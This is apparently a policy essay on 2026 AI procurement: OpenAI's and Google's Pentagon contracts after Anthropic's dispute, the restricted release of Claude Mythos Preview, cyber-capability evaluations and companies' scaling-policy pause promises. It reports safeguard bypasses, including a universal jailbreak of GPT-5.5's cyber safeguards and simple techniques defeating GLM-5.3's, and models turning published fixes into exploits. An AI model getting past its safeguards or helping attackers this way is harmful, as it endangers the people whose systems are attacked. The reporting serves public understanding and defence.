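On the evening of 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company's agreement contained the same two limits the government had just refused to accept from Anthropic. The next day, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claimed that the agreement had more safeguards than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. It also listed a third forbidden use, high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

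This claim depends largely on technology. OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, behind filters that it controls and updates, and its security-cleared engineers work alongside the users. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do. A filter can also block a request immediately, while a contract clause has no effect until somebody notices a breach. If the filters work as OpenAI describes, its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were, but nobody outside the classified networks can test the filters.

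The contract's wording is weaker: it allows use for all lawful purposes, then adds that the model will not direct autonomous weapons by itself where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren notes that no law forbids the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. Its own policy, a 2023 directive, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department decides what is appropriate.

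The department could also rewrite its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. But the published extract includes a date only beside the directive's testing requirements. The sentence about human control has no date, so the department could argue that it refers to whatever policy is in force at the time.

OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which a cloud-only contract doesn't permit. That is a good argument about a drone that must keep working after an enemy jams its radio, but a weapon with a reliable connection could still take instructions from a model in a data centre.

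*OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (Jeremy Kahn, 2026) suggested that the contract might only restate what existing law and policy already required. That would explain how Altman could accept "any lawful purpose" and still say the limits were in the agreement. Anthropic had wanted limits that applied even where the law set none.

### Data the government can buy

The law protects people least when the government buys information about them instead of collecting it. The military may not spy on Americans, but it may buy and combine commercial records about them. According to *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI*, the Department of War wanted to analyse such records in bulk, including location and web data. Fortune (2026) reported experts' warnings that AI can automatically turn scattered, harmless-looking details into a full picture of a person's life, and do so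 for huge numbers of people.

OpenAI's first wording ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could have left room for analysing purchased data about them. Altman soon conceded that he had rushed the deal and that it made the company look "opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March, OpenAI and the Defense Department added a ban on "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under the new text, deliberate tracking with purchased data counts as surveillance. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

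The amendment's ban on deliberate tracking seems to cover more than the commercially acquired information it mentions, because the phrase "including through" makes purchased data only an example. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are a bigger problem. An analyst who searches bought location records for a foreign agent will also see where nearby Americans went, and the clause may not cover that. Warren asked the department whether its contracts allow such incidental surveillance.

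The amendment also makes the department's quarrel with Anthropic harder to explain. The department punished Anthropic on a Friday for insisting on a surveillance limit, and by the following Monday it had put a similar limit in a rival's contract. It may have cared less about the limit than about who would enforce it, or it may have thought the amendment's qualified wording gave it enough freedom. Warren also asked whether the department had offered other companies terms that it never offered Anthropic. If it did, Anthropic lost the contract partly because of how it negotiated or who it was.

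### What OpenAI could do about a breach

OpenAI's statement says the company could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, calls this the only mechanism that could force the government to comply. Anthropic had also assumed it could leave, until the government designated it a supply chain risk, so OpenAI now knows that leaving might have similar consequences.

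Duffy's argument is strongest where OpenAI and the department disagree about what the contract means. It is weaker for uses a filter can recognise, because OpenAI can block those without leaving the contract. The department therefore has a reason to want control over the model's refusals as well as the contract.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an updated version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The government released that version in The Intercept's lawsuit. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted that version. OpenAI says the text was an earlier draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the final contract does not contain it.

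A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then within a day told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation because the Defense Department needed more time to investigate. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released pages is marked as a draft. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to the phrase, but the Defense Department almost certainly asked for it.

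### Google's looser terms

Google conceded more to the Pentagon than OpenAI did. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes the contract, which denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

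A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If the reported terms are accurate, Turner is right that Google can't enforce its position, though the position could still influence which projects its staff agree to help with.

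OpenAI had asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms it had. Either the department declined to offer them to Google or Google settled for less. By April the department had xAI and OpenAI under contract, so it needed Google less than it had needed a replacement in February. Google's weaker bargaining position could explain its looser terms, but so could Hegseth's January order on lawful use, which applied to every supplier.

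### Buying from several companies at once

When the Defense Department announced the eight agreements, Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). The department's press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, promised a design that "prevents AI vendor lock".

Not all of the eight companies that signed could replace Claude. Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX made models close to the frontier, and all three had accepted the lawful-use standard before May. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and Warren pointed out that Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had permission to run on the classified networks yet.

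Michael also said the department had deliberately included suppliers of open-source models. An open-weight model good enough for the work would free the department from even the limits OpenAI kept, although the best American ones were still well behind the closed models.

The department followed the same approach on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model there, in December 2025, and officials planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million people had used the platform, and Gemini was still the only leading model on it. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, almost nine months after Gemini, and that the dispute had derailed the plan for Claude.

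Smaller companies also gained from the search for alternatives. In April, *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported a surge of meeting requests and possible contracts for defence start-ups such as EdgeRunner AI and Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees. The meetings may not lead to sales, but they suggest that military buyers wanted more than one replacement for Claude.

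### The civilian clause that became narrower

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, also drafted a clause for civilian contracts that would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the draft followed the public break with Anthropic.

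Industry objected strongly, and in June GSA withdrew that licence. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revised clause let an agency use a model only for the purposes in its contract, and only with the features the supplier sells commercially. An agency that bought a model to summarise benefit claims could not then use it to monitor protesters just because that was legal. It would have to negotiate a contract for that purpose, and the supplier could refuse.

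The June draft could also shift to the supplier part of the switching cost that normally discourages customers from leaving. It required suppliers to follow "unbiased AI principles", and a supplier that ignored a written warning about a breach would have to pay reasonable costs of removing its model. Under the draft, contractors would also have to maximise their use of models from American companies under American control, which would make Chinese models a poor alternative for federal buyers however quickly they catch up.

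GSA issued the clause on 1 October, before formal rulemaking, as a deviation from its normal purchasing regulations. The clause incorporated some public comments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), and was due to take effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). GSA was still making changes that industry groups had requested, so it is unlikely to have restored the sweeping March licence.

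Military and civilian buyers therefore moved in opposite directions, probably in part because they negotiated differently. GSA published its draft, so all the suppliers could object to the same text at once. The Defense Department bargained with each company separately and kept the terms secret, so no supplier could be sure that its rivals would hold out. thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* calls "all lawful use" highly unusual contract language. GSA's retreat from that language in the civilian draft suggests that suppliers resist it when they can do so together.

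### Staff, customers and revenue

Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Amodei's two limits before their company took the contract. Pressure from staff may have contributed to the 2 March amendment, since OpenAI depends on people who can easily find other jobs. Demonstrators still protested against the deal on 6 March, displaying model killer robots outside the Capitol.

Staff pressure had less effect at Google. In 2018 an employee revolt led the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2026 almost 600 employees signed a letter against the new classified deal, but Fortune (2026) reported that management would not change its position. Refusing would also have achieved less this time, because OpenAI and xAI had already signed. Managers can tell unhappy staff that the military will have an equally good model either way.

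Anthropic's refusal probably helped attract the wave of new Claude users in March, but it alarmed companies that sell to the military. Duffy noted that several defence contractors had already begun moving to other AI suppliers. Some may have agreed with Anthropic's position, but a contractor still has to worry about relying on a company the government might ban, however good its model is.

Kahn reported that Anthropic expected at least $18 billion in revenue in 2026. Its defence agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or roughly half a percent of that revenue each year. Increasing sales to other customers by less than 1% would have made up for the lost sales, but not for the much larger losses that the designation threatened.

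Anthropic kept growing, but demand for AI was rising everywhere and the company released stronger models during the year, so its growth doesn't prove that the refusal helped its business. No one knows yet whether customers will pay for the restriction itself.

### Which uses the refusal affected

Anthropic had been willing to do most of the work that moved from Claude to its rivals. The department said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If that was true, Anthropic's refusal to allow those uses prevented neither in 2026. If the department changes its mind, the refusal would keep Claude out of the project but not its rivals. Google's reported terms would let the government analyze purchased data about Americans as long as the government's lawyers considered it legal.

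OpenAI's amendment is the best evidence that Anthropic changed anything. Critics could compare OpenAI's wording with Anthropic's two limits, and OpenAI strengthened its terms on surveillance within three days. It might eventually have done so under pressure from its own staff, but without a public dispute few people would have known what to ask for. The effect did not extend to Google, which accepted looser terms eight weeks later.

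Warren cites a New York Times report that department officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Claude was still missing from GenAI.mil when ChatGPT and Grok arrived in August, so the department and Anthropic had not reached a deal even after four months in which alternatives were available.

Google also refused some military work without a public fight. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that in February Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review. The Pentagon still gave it a classified contract two months later. When a supplier declines a project, the buyer can choose another company, and the supplier has no say over what happens next. Anthropic wanted a say over how its model was used after the military had already installed it, and this was much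 harder to get because rivals were willing to supply models without that condition.

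## Claude Mythos Preview and the time a restricted release bought

A developer can avoid some arguments about forbidden uses by choosing who gets its model. OpenAI tried something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of fluent text. In February OpenAI described the model but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. It then published larger and larger versions. Two researchers from Brown University released a replica of the full model in August. OpenAI published the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

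Interconnects' April 2026 article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* treats the danger from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as more tangible than the dangers behind earlier AI alarms that "came and went", such as the one over GPT-2. Its reason is that the world's computer systems are already full of flaws that a better hacking tool could exploit.

### Why Anthropic limited access

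Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the company had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times.

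An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of it, while a defender mostly needs to find the flaw and repair it. Anthropic feared that putting a model good at finding flaws and exploiting them on general sale would make attacks more frequent and more destructive, so it gave the model to defenders first.

The programme, Project Glasswing, began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Press reports usually put the total at around 40, and Anthropic later counted roughly 50. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

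Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with cyber capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* raised the possibility that the slow release had more to do with a shortage of computing power than with Anthropic's stated reason. Anthropic planned to charge about five times as much for Mythos Preview as for its Opus models, so it was probably expensive to run. Both explanations could be true. If Anthropic couldn't have served the general public anyway, the restriction lost it few sales, and the decision is weaker evidence of what the company would give up for safety.

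### GPT-5.5 as a rival

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. A week later the UK AI Security Institute published a comparison in which the two models were almost level. On the institute's expert tasks, short exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

That difference is within the margin of error. Earlier in April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had reported that Anthropic's model scored 73% on expert tasks. Both models scored far above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%).

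On the institute's 32-step network attack, GPT-5.5 finished two runs out of ten and Mythos Preview finished three. Ten runs each are too few to show which model is better, because two models that each had a 25% chance of finishing a run would differ by at least one finished run about four times in five.

But the institute had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The Glasswing partners received a stronger one, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the stronger version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten runs, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It also finished a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten runs, which no other model had done.

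A gap of six to three could still be luck, since two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The result on the second network makes luck a less likely explanation.

Epoch AI found a clearer lead on its cyber index, which mostly tests exploit development. In June it estimated that the partners' version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. At the trend's pace, a model as good as GPT-5.5 would have appeared in late July and one as good as Mythos Preview in early November, so Anthropic's lead in exploit development was about three and a half months.

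Epoch also explains why the first comparisons showed a tie. Some testers had used the early version, and both models scored close to the maximum on several of the older tests. Newer, harder tests showed a difference between them.

The lead was much less clear in finding flaws. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and called it a major advance. But XBOW also found that GPT-5.5, given more time, often did as well or better for less money. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, so they could buy a close substitute within three weeks. Anthropic's six-month minimum was too long for finding flaws, though less obviously wrong for developing exploits.

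### When each group got a comparable model

The next table dates the steps by which Mythos Preview, or something close to it, reached more people.

| Who gained access | Model | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 chosen organisations | Mythos Preview | 7 April | 0 |
| The public, with safeguards | GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 16 |
| About 150 more organisations | Mythos Preview | From 2 June | 56 |
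| The public, with safeguards | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 |
| Anyone, with weak safeguards | GLM-5.3 | August | 116–146 |
| Security professionals who apply | Mythos 5.1 and other Claude models | 6 October | 182 |
| Anyone, without effective limits | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 211 |

Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their own head start was longer than these figures suggest.

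OpenAI also restricted its model's cyber capabilities, but it sold GPT-5.5 to everyone with strict safeguards and gave vetted defenders versions with fewer safeguards through a programme called Trusted Access. The British institute needed only six hours to develop a *universal jailbreak*, a method that got past the safeguards on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but the institute couldn't confirm how well the final version worked. A determined attacker may therefore have been able to use much of GPT-5.5's cyber capability from April.

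Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's approach in June. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. Seven days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block many cyber requests. Internal and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Many users complained that the safeguards blocked too much. Anthropic can hardly have solved the problem in a week, so either the safeguards were nearly finished on 2 June or it had decided to accept imperfect ones.

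Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, remained restricted. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, each of which includes Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocks. The original Glasswing members moved into one of those levels.

Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 was probably close to Mythos Preview in some cyber work but not in the rest. Lee and Barry found that it was six to seven months behind closed models, which would put it level with those of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. But it was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding known flaws.

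Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against protected Claude models. A malicious user would therefore have found GLM-5.3 much easier to misuse than Fable 5, even for tasks at which Fable 5 was better.

The evidence is stronger for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On one of the institute's new simulated networks, Kimi finished three attacks out of ten and Mythos 5 finished two. On a harder version, Kimi finished one and Mythos 5 none (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos*). A successful attack cost about $42, and Kimi refused none of the tasks. Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model has very probably reached Mythos Preview's level at attacking networks, about seven months after the restricted release.

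Kimi may still be weaker at building exploits, where Mythos Preview had its clearest lead. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured that ability and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Users may be able to train some of it back. Still, Moonshot gave up some of its model's performance when it could have advertised that performance, and OpenAI gave its least restricted cyber models only to vetted defenders. These decisions are better evidence than anything in the Pentagon's new contracts that rivals sometimes adopt a similar limit, although fear of government action could explain them just as well as Anthropic's example could.

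### Flaws found and repairs installed

By 2 June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing of models for dangerous abilities, said that partners had sometimes found twice as many in a few weeks as they would normally find in a year. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 large organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Organisations often record a flaw publicly some time after finding it, so the counts for later months probably include more of the partners' discoveries.

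Mythos Preview may not deserve all the credit for the flaws the partners found. They also had up to $100 million in free use and a new reason to look hard, and cheaper models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

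The model's most modest result came from curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-tested one, but the result suggests that money and attention explain part of the jump in results elsewhere.

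Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in producing fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Both save time for the people who check each report. By June, Anthropic thought the slowest part of the work had shifted from finding flaws to verifying them, telling the software's maintainers and getting repairs out.

The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much protection the delay provided. Suppose that partners find 200 flaws a month for five months, and that it takes three months to verify each flaw, repair it and install the fix on users' machines. Defenders will have fixed 800 of the 1,000 flaws if attackers get an equally capable model without restrictions seven months after the search starts, but only 300 if attackers get it after four and a half months.

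Those two arrival times roughly match when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 were released. Organisations can't control when a follower catches up, but they can control their own repair times, and faster repairs help in both cases. If each repair took two months, defenders would close all 1,000 flaws before the later date and 500 before the earlier one.

Publishing a fix can also put users at risk, because attackers can study it to learn about the flaw before users receive the update. Security researchers call this interval the *patch gap*. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap in the web browser Firefox. The model used fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users to produce working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 in computing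 costs.

Mozilla had used Mythos Preview through Glasswing and rated it on a par with elite security researchers. Its experience suggests that early access can help an organisation find flaws but still leave its users exposed if repairs reach them slowly. Browsers are among the easier products to fix because they can update themselves. Hospitals and power companies often can't change their equipment without interrupting a service, so they need more time.

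Most of the critical infrastructure providers had less time with Mythos Preview than Anthropic's first group, which included few organisations from power, water or healthcare. Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in June, most of them critical infrastructure providers. These new organisations had at most two to three months with the model before GLM-5.3 came out, and at most five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security standards before it gained access, which shortened the time further.

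### Whether the delay mattered

In late June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and larger. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that progress in open-weight models made the debate over access pointless, and that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". He wanted governments to spend less effort on safeguards and export bans, and more on preparing for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

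Uren's main example is a hacker of limited skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Both were closed models with safeguards and were months behind the frontier by the time of the report. Together, they flagged ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren points out that a model cannot distinguish legitimate security testing from crime without information about the user's intent.

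That is a strong argument against relying on safeguards alone, but it partly supports vetted access, where the developer checks who the user is before lifting the blocks. Uren also concedes that in June nobody could simply tell an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign. He shows that a restriction must eventually fail, but Glasswing was meant to protect software in the meantime.

Even a temporary advantage is useful if defenders use it to fix security flaws, and AISI treats the time open-weight models take to catch up as advance notice. Interconnects, which opposes broad limits on open models, called a delay of six to 18 months between closed and open versions "a total blessing".

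Without the restriction, defenders would also have got Mythos Preview in April, but so would attackers who could get past its safeguards. The delay therefore helped most where defenders acted quickly and attackers had no good substitute. From 23 April, GPT-5.5 was a substitute for finding flaws, though its safeguards gave some protection. Unrestricted attackers probably had to wait until at least August for a substitute that could build exploits.

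Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, later doubted that the wait had prevented much harm. In early autumn he argued that an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have been "more or less fine", because little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. He expected attacks to increase, but by speeding up existing trends rather than jumping suddenly. In October a burst of critical flaws became public, and people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his view in Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" understated the cost and turbulence ahead.

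The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence about what an attacker could have done with Mythos Preview's weights in April. By August, defenders had spent four months using Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and other models to repair software. In April, an attacker would have faced software without those repairs. The October disclosures are also inconclusive, because a flaw can become public when a defender finds it as well as when a criminal uses it. Lambert took reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working.

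The cost of running a model as large as Mythos Preview would have limited the damage from a leak. In April, Interconnects guessed that it might need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, costing around $10,000 a day in total. Governments and organised criminals could afford that, but most individual hackers couldn't. The British institute's figure of $42 per successful attack with Kimi suggests that cost won't protect anyone for long.

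A restricted release also excludes defenders the developer doesn't choose. In May, The Decoder reported that Anthropic was blocking access for China and apparently for the European Union, while OpenAI had approached the EU about early access to a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. Interconnects objected that nobody should have to depend on one private company to judge the security of essential international infrastructure. A close rival reduces that problem, because a defender Anthropic turns away can apply to OpenAI.

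The delay was probably worthwhile, mainly for the organisations that joined in April and could update their software quickly. Nobody can reliably estimate how many attacks it prevented. The same choice will come up again, because the British institute has found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra can complete its hardest network, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027, so defenders once again have some months to prepare.

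### Washington's interest in Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview while the Defense Department was treating the company as a supply chain risk. If a lead over rivals restores a supplier's bargaining power, the government should have become more willing to compromise in April, when Anthropic had a capability that officials wanted and no rival had publicly matched.

Parts of the government did become friendlier. Anthropic was already discussing the model's cyber abilities with officials when it announced Glasswing, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model. The agency belongs to the Defense Department, so one part of the department seems to have wanted Anthropic's newest model while the department's leadership was removing Claude from classified networks.

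In late April, the White House also urged Anthropic, on national security grounds, not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios. Anthropic did not announce an expansion of access until 2 June, after what it described as several weeks of close work with the government and others. If officials' concerns delayed the expansion, power and water companies lost some of the time that the restriction was meant to give them.

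The government went much further on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign nationals from other users, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner, had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the technique had uncovered only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and named GPT-5.5 as an equally capable alternative. Anthropic was now using its rival's progress to argue for lighter treatment,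 which also weakened any claim that the government needed Anthropic in particular.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations, four days before it lifted the controls for everyone. Officials evidently valued the model enough to want access before other users. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited two weeks of work with Anthropic to align Fable with American interests. Lutnick described this as a process to "analyze and approve" the model, although Anthropic had not needed formal approval to release it.

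Anthropic still won no concession in its original dispute with the Defense Department. Mythos gave officials a reason to cooperate with the company but also to restrict its sales, and Anthropic had to negotiate for 18 days to get its products back on the market.

The episode is a poor test of how a longer or broader lead would affect bargaining power, because Anthropic's advantage was mostly in one field and OpenAI had a close substitute within weeks. By early May, OpenAI was helping federal agencies, state and local governments and foreign allies sign up for its less restricted cyber models. An agency that wanted help finding software flaws could therefore go to OpenAI without reaching an agreement with Anthropic.

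## Promises to pause or slow down when rivals are close

During Project Glasswing, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale but went on building stronger models. A company that stops training gives up more than one that only delays a release, because a close rival can take the lead within weeks. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, when the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were almost equally capable.

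### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be, and each level required its own safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with those safeguards. The October 2024 revision kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate protection.

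The promise was always partly conditional. In a footnote to the 2024 revision, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. Anthropic also changed some of the terms. In May 2025, for example, it decided that its third level of security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It gave technical reasons, but a company that writes its own rules can easily find reasons to change them.

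Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the automatic stop. Semafor quotes a board member who described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic now lists the steps it will take regardless of what its rivals do separately from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it commits only to the first list. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and every three to six months it publishes a report on its models' risks.

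Anthropic said it dropped the promise because of a collective action problem, in which a careful company that stopped alone would leave careless ones to set the pace. Yet in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected to have to break it. That was more honest than keeping a promise it did not intend to honour, but it also means that nobody saw what Anthropic would have lost by pausing alone.

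thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Rivals can draw the same conclusion, which makes Anthropic's next promise less useful as a basis for cooperation.

### What each company does if its rivals are careless

Anthropic replaced the old promise with three narrower ones that depend on its competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already included an appendix for them. The table gives the July version and adds the case that none of the three covers.

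| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it does |
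| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close, and at least one has weak safeguards | No delay |

The last row matters most while leads are short. OpenAI was within a point of Anthropic on Epoch AI's September scores, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it. The second promise doesn't apply if even one competitor with a comparable model is careless. The policy therefore commits Anthropic to stop only when it would lose little by stopping, or when those competitors are all already careful.

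If Anthropic goes ahead because its rivals pose much the same risk, it must meet extra conditions. It must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, what the world gains from its continuing, and what it has done to persuade governments to act. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must approve. It must also admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already create. These conditions would make a decision to continue more embarrassing but would not prevent it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has also stated that the company may pause in cases the appendix does not cover.

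The delays apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of the automation of AI research. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July, and admits it has been hard to define. Under the July wording, steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help.

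Anthropic may already be close to the threshold, by Dario Amodei's own account. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If that acceleration amounts to a doubling, the promises about competitors take effect, and the next question is whether Anthropic has a "significant" lead, a term the policy does not quantify.

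OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its safeguards in a given area of danger if it had rigorously confirmed that another developer had released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

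In February 2025, Google DeepMind described the measures in its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its standards, within limits, if a rival is careless, but does not require it to be more careful when it has a comfortable lead. Anthropic's first promise requires it to use any lead it gains for safety. Google's wording gave it the most freedom, because it set no test for deciding when other companies had done too little. All three companies had recognized the same problem, and none had promised to stop while an equally capable rival continued.

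### How long a leader could stop

The value of a promise to spend a lead depends on how long the lead would last once the leader stopped. Gan models this for two countries. Capability runs from 0, a model that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's progress has two parts:

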